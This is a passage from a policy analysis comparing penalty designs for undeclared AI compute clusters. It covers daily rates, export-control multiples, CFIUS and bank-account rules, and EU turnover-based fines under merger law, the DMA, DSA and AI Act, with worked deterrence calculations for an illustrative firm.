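S.5061 and the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal avoid a low maximum penalty by setting a daily minimum instead. In principle, the government could ask a court for $11 million a day under either bill. But neither has a formula for going above the minimum. Reaching $11 million under S.5061 would mean multiplying the only figure in the law by a hundred, which a judge would probably hesitate to do.

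### What the same rates do to a small operator

A daily rate is the same for every operator unless the law adjusts it. The university laboratory with 18 H100s has hardware worth about $560,000. Its maximum penalty would exceed that on the twelfth day at $50,000 a day, and on the first day at $1 million a day. The laboratory may also take longer to notice its mistake than a company with a legal department. The illustrative firm could treat $50,000 a day as a minor expense, but if the laboratory didn't know about the form for a year, it could owe $18.25 million at that rate.

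The data-centre bills mostly avoid this problem because their thresholds are high. A site with 18,000 H100s has chips worth more than $500 million, so its owner can afford a few days of $50,000 penalties. The draft AI treaty's threshold starts at 16 chips. If a legislature combined that threshold with the daily rates in these bills, the penalties could bankrupt small laboratories without deterring the largest companies.

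Officials could charge the laboratory much less than the maximum, except under Durbin's fixed sum, but it could not count on their leniency.

Basing the penalty on the size of the facility, as H.R. 9183 does, could solve part of the problem. A penalty of $86 per chip per day would cost the illustrative firm about $4 billion over a year, the amount needed to deter it if the chance of detection is 10%. The laboratory would owe about $1,500 a day, or $10,800 if it filed a week late. H.R. 9183 leaves the amount to the EPA, which could choose a rate like this, but a future administration could replace it with a trivial one. Putting the rate in the act would be safer.

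At $86 per chip per day, the laboratory would still owe more than $560,000 if it had unknowingly broken the rule for a year. The act could deal with this by counting days from the deadline only for wilful violations. For careless ones, the count would start perhaps 30 days after a notice from the authority, and a laboratory that filed within that time would pay nothing. If the act counted recklessness as wilful, a large company would find it hard to pass off a hidden $4 billion cluster as a careless mistake.

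## Penalties tied to transaction value or to the hidden asset

A rate per chip makes the penalty grow with the cluster, but someone has to choose the rate and revise it as chips change. American export control law uses the price of the goods instead. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A company that ships $10 million of equipment without a licence can owe up to $20 million, while one that ships a $10,000 spare part can owe up to $374,000.

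Under this formula, the penalty for an undeclared cluster could be trivial or enormous, depending on whether a court finds that a missing declaration involves a transaction.

### The Applied Materials settlement

Applied Materials is a Californian company that makes machines for chip factories. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), BIS accused it of 56 illegal shipments or attempted shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. The goods were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. Applied Materials partly built them in the United States and finished them in South Korea. It argued that this made them foreign products that needed no American licence, but BIS rejected the argument because production had begun in the United States.

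The goods were worth about $126 million, an average of $2.25 million per shipment. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) described as the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. If the law had set only the fixed sum per violation, the maximum for 56 violations would have been $21 million.

The penalty was 0.9% of Applied Materials' revenue of about $28.4 billion in the financial year that ended in October 2025, or roughly three days' sales. A company deciding whether to make an illegal sale should compare the penalty with what it gains from that sale rather than with its total revenue. Applied Materials normally keeps a little under half of its revenue after production costs, so it may have earned about $60 million from these shipments, a quarter of the penalty.

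If the profit on a sale is a share *m* of its price and the penalty is twice the price, the expected penalty exceeds the profit when the detection probability is above *m*/2. A company whose profit is half the price would be deterred if the authority caught and punished more than a quarter of such sales. The formula's main advantage is that this threshold doesn't depend on the size of the sale.

Officials often settle for less than the maximum. In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million for causing 13 illegal transfers within China. CM Trade Law's *Export Control Compliance* puts the value of the goods at about $2.8 million, so the maximum was at least $5.6 million. There were reasons for leniency, since independent distributors had carried out the transfers and Exyte had disclosed them itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty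 for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026). But if penalties were usually about half the value of the goods, a company with a 50% margin could profit from illegal sales unless detection was almost certain.

### The bills to raise the maximums

David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee on February 24, 2026, that the maximum penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to make companies take compliance seriously (Peters, 2026). He compared them with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the law on arms exports allows. He also said that violators were exploiting his office's small staff by diverting more goods through increasingly complex international networks.

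His comparison concerns the fixed part of the formula. At $1.2 million each, 56 violations would come to $67 million, about a quarter of what Applied Materials paid. A higher fixed sum would mainly affect low-value shipments and violations with no obvious value.

BIS had also made little use of its existing powers. It reports imposing about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with about $16 million in 2024, although Congress had not changed the formula. The law firm Torres Trade Law quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, as complaining that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business" and saying that this had changed. Larger penalties within the existing limits may therefore achieve some of what Peters wants from higher limits.

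The U.S. House bill *H.R. 5853* (2025), introduced by Keith Self and Michael McCaul, would raise the act's fixed sum from $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) to $1.2 million and the multiple from twice the transaction's value to four times. The maximum penalty for Applied Materials would have been about $505 million, or 1.8% of its revenue, but the bill would apply only to violations committed after it became law. If the penalty were four times the price, a detection probability above 12.5% would deter a company that keeps half the price as profit.

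A separate bill, H.R. 8202, would give the government ten years to bring an export control case instead of the usual five. Applied Materials' earliest shipments were more than five years old when it settled. Companies under investigation often agree to extend the deadline, but a company that nobody suspects has no reason to.

For clusters, a longer period could matter as much as a larger multiple. Suppose that, after the illustrative firm's year of concealment, evidence has a 3% chance of coming to light each year. The authority then has a 14% chance of finding out within five years and a 26% chance within ten, so extending the period from five years to ten would cut the penalty needed to deter the firm from $2.8 billion to $1.5 billion. The record-keeping period would have to grow to match.

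Both bills have strong support, but neither appears to have become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee voted 44–0 on April 22 to send each bill to the full House. In September, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, still described legislation to raise the fines as pending. Like the data-centre bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

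### A missing declaration has no price

The export control formula uses the value of the transaction that is "the basis of the violation". For an illegal export, that transaction is the sale. But a company that fails to declare a cluster may have bought and installed its chips legally, and broken the law only by not filing the declaration. Its lawyers would argue that no transaction was the basis of the violation, so only the fixed sum applies.

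The illustrative firm would then owe at most $374,000 for a missing declaration, an amount it would earn in just over eight hours by hiding the cluster. If the same sentence of the law were read as counting the cluster's $4 billion cost as the value of the transaction, the maximum would be $8 billion, which is more than 21,000 times as much and equals 16% of the firm's turnover. That would deter the firm at any detection probability above 5%.

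BIS already punishes one kind of missing report, and the penalties have been very small. American companies must tell the bureau if a customer asks them to join a foreign boycott that the United States opposes, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. In 2023 Regal Beloit's subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates paid $283,500 for 84 failures to report such requests, and the data storage company Quantum paid $151,875 for 45. Both paid $3,375 per missing report, about 1% of the maximum. Although these requests usually arrive in the paperwork for an order, officials don't necessarily base the penalty on the value of the sale.

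A legislature that copied the export control formula into an implementing act might therefore think the maximum penalty was $8 billion when it was $374,000. Raising the fixed sum to $1.2 million, as H.R. 5853 proposes, would hardly help, since the illustrative firm earns that much in 26 hours. The act needs to base the penalty on the value of the undeclared cluster.

### Laws that put a price on what someone hides

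The American penalty for wilfully hiding a foreign bank account is already tied to the hidden asset, and can reach half the account's balance. To calculate it, the government needs only the balance at the time of the violation, which a bank statement can show. It does not have to identify any payment into or out of the account.

Isac Schwarzbaum, who had failed to report accounts in Switzerland and Costa Rica, challenged penalties that the tax authority had based on each account's highest balance during the year. The courts found that the authority should have used the balance on the filing deadline. A person can lower that figure by emptying the account the day before, and a company could likewise move chips out of a building. An implementing act should therefore use the cluster's highest value during the period of concealment.

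Foreign investors must notify CFIUS, an American government committee, before they complete certain investments in companies that handle critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Since December 2024, the maximum penalty for failing to do so has been $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Like the owner of an undeclared cluster, the investor breaks the law by failing to declare something, but in this case it is a purchase, so it has a price. The same would be true under the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule that would require Americans to notify the department of some investments in foreign technology companies.

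If an investor breaks a security agreement with the government, the maximum CFIUS penalty can also depend on what the investor's stake in the American company was worth at the time of the violation. This is a closer model for clusters than the export control formula, because a company may break its duty to declare years after buying the chips.

The table applies each formula to one missing declaration by the illustrative firm. The third column gives the detection probability above which the larger penalty would deter the firm. None of the sums in the last column would deter it, even if detection were certain.

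| Formula | Maximum if the cluster's cost counts | Deters above a detection probability of | Maximum if it does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control: $374,000 or twice the value | $8 billion | 5% | $374,000 |
| H.R. 5853: $1.2 million or four times the value | $16 billion | 2.5% | $1.2 million |
| Foreign investment: $5 million or the value | $4 billion | 10% | $5 million |
| Foreign bank accounts: $100,000 or half the value | $2 billion | 20% | $100,000 |

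The firm misses four quarterly declarations. If each one counted separately, every figure would be four times as high, and the export control maximum would reach $32 billion for a cluster that cost $4 billion. Penalties for undeclared bank accounts can multiply in this way. In 2014 a Florida jury found that Carl Zwerner had wilfully failed to report a Swiss account in three different years, and the penalties, at half the balance for each year, added up to more than the account had ever held. He later settled for less. The tax authority's manual now normally limits the total for all years to half of the highest combined balance. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bittner* does not prevent this multiplication, because it concerned non-wilful violations. An implementing act could prevent it by counting each cluster's value only once, however many declarations the company misses.

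### What a cluster is worth

The purchase price is the easiest value to prove, because both the buyer and the seller should have invoices. It is also hard to dispute years later, when the chips may be obsolete. If the illustrative firm's cluster lost a quarter of its value every year, it would be worth less than $1.3 billion after four years. A penalty based on current value would therefore shrink the longer a company hid its cluster.

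But companies can disagree with officials about prices even when they have invoices. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalties Issued for Export Violations* describes a case in which an American company paid $1 million after misjudging whether foreign-made products needed a licence. The products needed one if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of their value, and BIS said the company had used the wrong methods to calculate that share. The act would similarly have to specify whether a cluster's value includes the building, cooling equipment and network cables, and whether a bulk discount reduces the penalty.

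If the maximum penalty depended on the price paid for the chips, two companies with equally powerful clusters could face very different maximums. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres and has manufacturers produce them, so it may pay far less per chip than a customer would pay for similar performance. Smuggled chips can cost much more than legal ones. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

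A penalty based on the cluster's rental value grows each day the cluster stays hidden, while one based on its purchase price does not. At twice the purchase price, the illustrative firm owes up to $8 billion whether it hides the cluster for one day or five years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the firm's 128,000 chips would cost about $2.2 billion to rent for a year, and a penalty of twice the rent would deter the firm if the detection probability was above 9%. This threshold is the same whether the firm hides the cluster for a month or for several years, as long as its gain grows at the same rate as the rent. The $86 per chip per day needed to deter the firm at a detection probability of 10% is about 1.8 times the rent.

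Rents also change quickly, and a company might have to pay much more per chip for 128,000 networked chips than for a few. An official would need a published price index or an expert's estimate, and the company would probably bring its own expert.

A legislature could avoid relying on market prices by basing the penalty on computing power. BIS measures chips in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800. At $2 per unit, the illustrative firm would owe about $4 billion, roughly the price of its chips. It would owe the same amount if it had designed the chips itself, received a discount or bought them from smugglers. But newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, so the penalty would rise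 relative to the chips' price unless someone kept lowering the rate. The university laboratory with 18 H100s would owe about $570,000, so this penalty, like any based on the full value of the hardware, should apply only to wilful violations.

None of these measures accounts for a cluster whose use is worth far more than its chips. If a forbidden training run is worth $5 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty needed to deter it is $50 billion, more than 12 times what the hardware cost. A cluster's value is a reasonable substitute for the company's gain only when the company uses the cluster for ordinary business.

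### Leased chips

Many companies run clusters they don't own. The owner might be a cloud provider or a separate company that borrowed money to buy the chips. If the penalty depended on what the violator owned, an operator that leased all its chips would owe only the fixed sum.

BIS's penalty guidelines generally treat the value of a lease as the value of the transaction, so the penalty would depend on the length of the contract. If the firm leased its cluster for a year at $2 per chip per hour, the maximum penalty would be about $4.5 billion. If it signed a new lease every month and the authority could prove only the latest one, the maximum would be about $370 million, which is less than the firm's gain for the year.

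An implementing act could base the penalty on the full value of the cluster, whoever owns it, and make the owner and the operator jointly liable for it. Each would then have a reason to check that the other had filed. An owner that leases out chips in small batches might not know that its customers have networked them into one cluster, so it should be able to avoid liability by showing that it asked them. Customers who rent part of a declared cluster for a few hours should not have to file anything.

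### When a missing report becomes an export violation

Until recently, companies could get around export controls by renting computing power, since renting involved no export. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could use them over the internet if the chips stayed in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

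BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of TPP, or about 760 H100s, which would have cost roughly $24 million in 2025. This threshold is between the 100 and 1,000 H100s in the treaty proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, and is less than 1% of the reporting threshold that BIS proposed in 2024.

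The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system, so an operator cannot escape it just by spreading connected chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Some of that separation would be honest compliance, but the advice also shows how quickly companies start to plan around a threshold.

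A separate part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips there without a licence, but only if the supplier files certain reports. The penalty for a missing report could therefore be based on the value of a large transaction.

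Suppose the illustrative firm is American and builds its $4 billion cluster in Malaysia. If the supplier files the reports, nobody needs a licence. If it doesn't, BIS could argue that the exemption never applied and that the supplier exported $4 billion of chips illegally. The maximum penalty would then be $8 billion. Dividing up the deliveries wouldn't change that total, since 40 shipments worth $100 million each would carry a maximum of $200 million each. If a duty to declare clusters used the same formula but no exemption depended on the declaration, the firm might be fined only $374,000 for failing to declare the same chips.

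BIS has not yet tested this argument and is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027. A supplier that filed late would reply that it broke a paperwork rule after a lawful export. The duty to file also falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which may not be the company that runs the cluster. But export control law also punishes companies that cause someone else's violation, as it did Exyte, so an operator that gave its supplier false information could be liable too.

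A transaction could be harder to value when the chips don't move. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years earlier for another purpose. A data centre that was already serving them above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. For a cluster just above the threshold, the value of the transaction might be the $24 million the chips cost, or the $13 million customers pay in a year at $2 per chip per hour.

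An implementing act could allow companies to buy AI chips only on condition that they declare any cluster they build with them. A company that broke the condition would have made an illegal purchase, and the invoice would show the value of that purchase. For companies that design their own chips, the act could treat delivery from the factory as the purchase. The condition could not cover chips that companies bought before the act took effect, so for those the act would still have to state that the penalty depends on the value of the undeclared cluster.

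## Penalties scaled to company turnover in the European Union

A penalty tied to a cluster's value requires someone to value the cluster. EU law mostly bases penalties on turnover instead, which a large company's auditors have already checked. Turnover normally means the annual worldwide sales of the whole corporate group. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for completing a large merger without notifying it. The maximum fine for the illustrative firm would be $5 billion, enough to deter it from hiding its cluster if the probability of detection was above 8%.

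But 10% is only the maximum. The Commission's actual fines for missing or false notifications have mostly been below 1%.

### Why the maximum depends on turnover

EU merger law once capped fines at fixed amounts, as American chemical weapons law does. The old regulation allowed no more than €50,000 for each false statement. When the packaging company Tetra Laval wanted to buy a competitor in 2001, it did not tell the Commission about a new technology called Tetra Fast. The Commission fined it €90,000 for leaving this out of two documents, according to the Czech law firm KSB's *Fines for providing incorrect information* (2004). A new regulation raised the limit to 1% of turnover from May 2004, and in 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for a similar offence.

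Inflation does not erode a maximum fine based on turnover, and the maximum rises as a company grows. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reasoned in a 1983 judgment about the hi-fi maker Pioneer that total turnover roughly indicates a company's size and economic power. The limit also protects companies from fines out of all proportion to their size.

Counting worldwide sales greatly increases the possible fine. If the illustrative firm made a fifth of its sales in the EU, 10% of its EU sales would be $1 billion, compared with $5 billion for 10% of its worldwide sales. The firm can use a hidden cluster to serve customers anywhere, so its European sales are a poor measure of what it gains.

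### Whose turnover counts

EU competition law treats companies under common control as a single "undertaking". If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the courts presume that it controls the subsidiary and let the Commission fine both. The parent can try to prove otherwise but seldom succeeds. This rule would stop the firm from avoiding a fine by putting its $4 billion cluster in an indebted subsidiary. It also affects the turnover calculation. Merger law ignores sales between members of a group, so a subsidiary that ran the cluster only for its parent would have no turnover if officials looked at it alone.

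It is not always clear which companies belong to a group. In 2013 the Court of Justice accepted that both owners of a 50–50 joint venture could be liable for its conduct. A cluster with five equal owners would be a harder case, since there may be no single owner who controls it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Commission officials were considering whether to count the sales of Elon Musk's other private companies, such as SpaceX, when calculating the maximum fine for the social network X. An implementing act could avoid such disputes by specifying who is liable, for instance every owner with a stake above 20%.

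The relevant year is normally the last one before the Commission's decision, which suits a fast-growing industry. If an AI developer had sales of $2 billion when it hid a cluster and $50 billion in the year before the decision, the 10% maximum would be $5 billion instead of $200 million. If the company has stopped trading by the time of the decision, the Court has allowed the Commission to use the company's last full year of normal business.

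### The maximums in four laws

The merger regulation requires companies to notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) restricts how a handful of very large platforms, called "gatekeepers", treat their competitors and customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal goods and content. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems.

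The EU's merger rules, Digital Markets Act (DMA), Digital Services Act (DSA) and AI Act all set maximum penalties as shares of turnover, and most set a lower maximum for wrong or missing information. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*, give the limits on information fines and daily penalties for mergers, and the law firm Stibbe gives those for the DMA. The DSA's 6% limit appears in The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). The AI Act's legal texts are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

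| Law | Breaking the main duty | Wrong or missing information | Daily payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger regulation | 10% | 1% | 5% of average daily turnover |
| DMA | 10%, or 20% for a repeat offence | 1% | 5% of average daily turnover |
| DSA | 6% | 1% | 5% of average daily turnover |
| AI Act, providers of general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | No rate |
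| AI Act, other operators | 7% or €35 million for forbidden uses of AI; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 1% or €7.5 million | Left to national law |

EU laws set different maximum fines for failing to notify. A company that completes a large merger without telling the Commission risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, while a platform that fails to report that it has grown big enough to be a gatekeeper risks at most 1%. One explanation is that everybody can see a platform with tens of millions of users, so the Commission can designate it as a gatekeeper without its help. An undeclared cluster is harder to see than a large merger or platform, so failing to declare one should carry the 10% maximum.

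If a legislature copied the lower limit for incomplete information, a company could reduce its maximum penalty for hiding one cluster by declaring its others. For the illustrative firm, the maximum would fall from $5 billion to $500 million. The AI Act avoids this for model providers by setting the same limit for incomplete information as for breaking the main duty.

The next table applies each percentage to the illustrative firm, which has a turnover of $50 billion and gains $400 million. It assumes that officials impose the maximum.

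| Share of turnover | Maximum fine | Deters above a detection probability of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | 80% |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| 6% | $3 billion | 13% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 8% |

The DMA's 20% limit for repeat offenders would allow a fine of up to $10 billion, which would deter the firm even if the authority found and punished only 4% of hidden clusters. The 1% limit would deter the firm only if the authority found and punished 80% of them.

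### Daily payments

The Commission can also make a company pay for each day it disobeys a decision. For the illustrative firm, 5% of average daily turnover is about $6.8 million. That is more than six times what the firm earns each day by hiding the cluster, and almost seven times the highest daily rate in the American data-centre bills. A company with a turnover of $50 million would pay about $6,800 a day at the same rate.

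Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20*, which reproduces part of the DMA, shows that the Commission may impose daily penalty payments to make a company supply correct and complete information, among other purposes. The days are counted from a date the Commission sets in its decision, so the payments, like a daily penalty counted from a notice, cannot punish the company for the year in which it hid the cluster.

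The Commission has imposed such payments on Microsoft under similar rules in competition law. It had ordered Microsoft to give competitors technical documentation, and in 2006 it decided that the documentation was still incomplete. Microsoft had to pay €1.5 million a day for 187 days, or €280.5 million in total. Sometimes the threat of periodic payments is enough to change a company's conduct. When the Commission fined Apple under the DMA in 2025, it also threatened periodic payments if the breach continued, as the news site PYMNTS reported. These could have reached five per cent of Apple's daily turnover, or more than $50 million a day. Apple changed its App Store terms just before its 60-day deadline ran out.

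The AI Act is weaker on periodic payments. Article 101 mentions them when it lists what officials should consider, but it sets no rate and does not clearly give the Commission power to impose them on model providers.

### The AI Act's duty to notify

The closest thing to a cluster declaration now in force in the EU is the duty to notify the European Commission of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The law presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test them and guard against accidents and misuse. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, which is ten times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training.

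The company must give notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to give notice before training begins. They must report how many operations they expect to use and how they estimated the number. At the efficiency the treaty's drafters assume, the illustrative firm's 128,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about 22 hours.

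If a company does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can still put the model on its list once officials find it. The company then has the same duties as if it had notified. A cluster law should likewise let the authority add an undeclared cluster to the register without waiting for the company to file a form.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

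Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. No fine under Article 101 had become public by early December, which is unsurprising four months into the new powers. The nearest precedent therefore offers no evidence yet on whether the penalty makes companies notify.

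The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these fines, gives the Commission five years to impose one. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Whether that helps depends on when a failure to notify is considered to end. In merger law, the Court of Justice has treated failing to notify as an offence committed at a single moment, and going ahead without approval as one that continues until approval is granted. If a court took the same view of clusters, the five years would start on the missed filing date, and a company could escape a penalty by staying quiet until they ran out. This is another reason for an implementing act to treat the violation as continuing until the company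 files.

The duty to notify also applies to models and not to the chips that trained them, a gap that a cluster register would need to fill. A company can own 128,000 chips and have nothing to notify if it uses them to run existing models or rents them out. The Act regulates those who put models on the market, so a developer that kept a powerful model entirely to itself could argue that it had no duty either.

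### What the Commission has charged for false and missing notifications

Merger control has a longer record, and it covers both false notifications and missing ones.

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017, after the company admitted the offence and cooperated, the Commission fined it €110 million but left the merger approval in place. The fine was about 0.6% of the $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

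In January 2017, while seeking approval to buy a maker of wind turbine blades, General Electric falsely told the Commission that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering customers a much bigger turbine. General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a correct one 11 days later. In 2019, the Commission fined it €52 million.

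Altice, a telecoms group, notified the European Commission of its purchase of PT Portugal but began controlling the company before the Commission had approved the deal. In 2018 the Commission fined it €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for going ahead without approval. Altice objected to paying twice for the same conduct, but the courts accepted both fines. The General Court, which hears appeals against Commission decisions, cut the notification fine by 10%, partly because Altice had told officials about the deal before signing it. In 2023 the Court of Justice reduced that fine slightly further, leaving a total of about €115 million.

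Canon's case was closer to concealment through the structure of a deal. In 2016 the camera maker wanted to buy Toshiba's medical equipment business quickly. An intermediate buyer paid €800 for 95% of the shares, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and an option on the rest. Canon exercised the option once it had approval. The Commission regarded the two steps as one purchase and fined Canon €28 million in 2019. The General Court upheld the fine in 2022. An AI company might similarly let a friendly owner hold chips while it keeps an option to buy them, so an implementing act should count chips that an operator has the right to acquire.

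The largest fine went to Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. It completed its purchase of the cancer-test company Grail in 2021 while the Commission was still examining the deal. Illumina had not hidden anything, but in 2023 the Commission fined it €432 million, roughly the 10% maximum, for going ahead without approval. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had had no power to review the deal, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

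The table converts each original fine into a rough share of the company's turnover and applies that share to the illustrative firm.

| Company | Offence | Original fine | Share of turnover | Same share for the illustrative firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | False information | €110 million | 0.4% | $220 million |
| General Electric | False information | €52 million | 0.05% | $25 million |
| Altice | Late notification and early control | €124.5 million | 0.5% | $265 million |
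| Canon | Late notification and early purchase | €28 million | 0.09% | $45 million |
| Illumina | Completing the deal during the review | €432 million, later withdrawn | 10% | $5 billion |

The illustrative firm would gain 0.8% of its turnover by hiding its cluster. Every fine in the table except Illumina's is a smaller share of turnover, so at those rates the firm would profit even if the authority were certain to find the cluster.

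The fines may have been low partly because the companies gained little from the offences. The Commission said that Facebook's false answer had not changed its decision to approve the merger, and it approved the Altice, Canon and General Electric deals too. None of those companies obviously earned hundreds of millions from the offence. If officials found that a company had earned $400 million from a hidden cluster, they might set a fine much closer to the maximum. Under the AI Act's general rules on fines, national authorities are to consider any financial benefit from the offence, whether it was intentional and whether the company reported it.

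Illumina's case is better evidence on deterrence, because the Commission found that the company had weighed the risk of a fine against the large fee it would owe Grail if the deal collapsed. The Commission also found that Illumina had considered what it might earn even if it eventually had to sell Grail. Illumina set aside about $450 million in its accounts for the fine months before the Commission imposed it. It treated the maximum fine as a cost and went ahead openly. However, Illumina had argued from the start that the Commission had no jurisdiction, and turned out to be right, so its estimate of the expected penalty may have been far below 10% of turnover.

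These cases provide little evidence about hidden violations. Large mergers are public, so the Commission usually hears about them. The false answers were harder to catch. WhatsApp's announcement of the new feature exposed one, and a third party reported the other, but a company running a secret cluster has no reason to announce it.

### Fines under the two digital acts

The Commission's first fines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), in 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, each about 0.14% of turnover. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that these were far below the 10% maximum and expected later fines to be much higher. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026). This was the largest DMA fine so far in euros,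 but only about 0.25% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission imposed it while the United States was threatening new tariffs. Such pressure could lower fines when the company and the authority belong to different countries.

X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, then the largest fine under the act, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). This was around 0.4% of the turnover of its parent company, Alibaba, which is well over €100 billion. The Commission also ordered AliExpress to submit a compliance plan by October 20, and could add periodic payments if it did not obey, according to the law firm Sorainen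 (2026).

Temu, another marketplace, paid a similar share. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's plan in October after a €200 million fine. Three weeks later, the Commission provisionally found that Temu was still not doing enough about illegal products, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Sorainen reports that in July the Commission had also provisionally found that Temu had failed to answer several requests for documents in a separate investigation into foreign subsidies. Temu can still contest both findings. If they stand, the €200 million fine was not enough to make Temu cooperate generally.

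None of these fines on large groups reached 0.8% of turnover. A legislature that wants the 10% maximum to deter should therefore also give officials a starting point for calculating fines. For a wilful failure to declare a cluster, the act could set that starting point at 8% of turnover and let officials go lower only for listed reasons. It could also set a minimum fine, since the percentages in EU law are only maximums.

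### When turnover is the wrong measure

Turnover measures a company's size, not what it gained from an offence or the harm it did. Suppose two companies hide identical clusters and each gains $400 million. One has a turnover of $50 billion and the other $5 billion. If the maximum fine is 10% of turnover, the larger company faces up to $5 billion, which is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is above 8%. The smaller company faces up to $500 million, so the chance of detection would have to be above 80% to deter it.

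Turnover does not measure profit, so the same percentage fine is harder on a company with low profit margins. A supermarket chain that keeps 3% of its sales as profit would need more than three years to earn back a fine of 10% of annual turnover, while a software company that keeps 30% would need four months.

AI makes the mismatch worse because developers often buy chips long before they have customers. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. The Illumina case involved a similar problem. EU merger thresholds depend on turnover, and the deal fell below them because Grail had no sales in Europe, even though its price was more than $7 billion. The Commission tried to review the deal through referrals from national authorities, but the Court of Justice disallowed this.

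The AI Act's "whichever is higher" rule is meant to cover companies like this. It raises the maximum fine for any model provider with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of that turnover is less than €15 million. But €15 million is very little compared with the cost of a large cluster. A new developer with sales of $200 million and a $4 billion cluster would face a maximum fine of roughly $17 million. If it gained as much from hiding the cluster as the illustrative firm does, it would make that amount in 16 days.

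Raising the fixed sum to $4 billion would deter the developer if the probability of detection were 10%, but the same maximum would apply to a university laboratory with 18 chips, so no single sum suits both.

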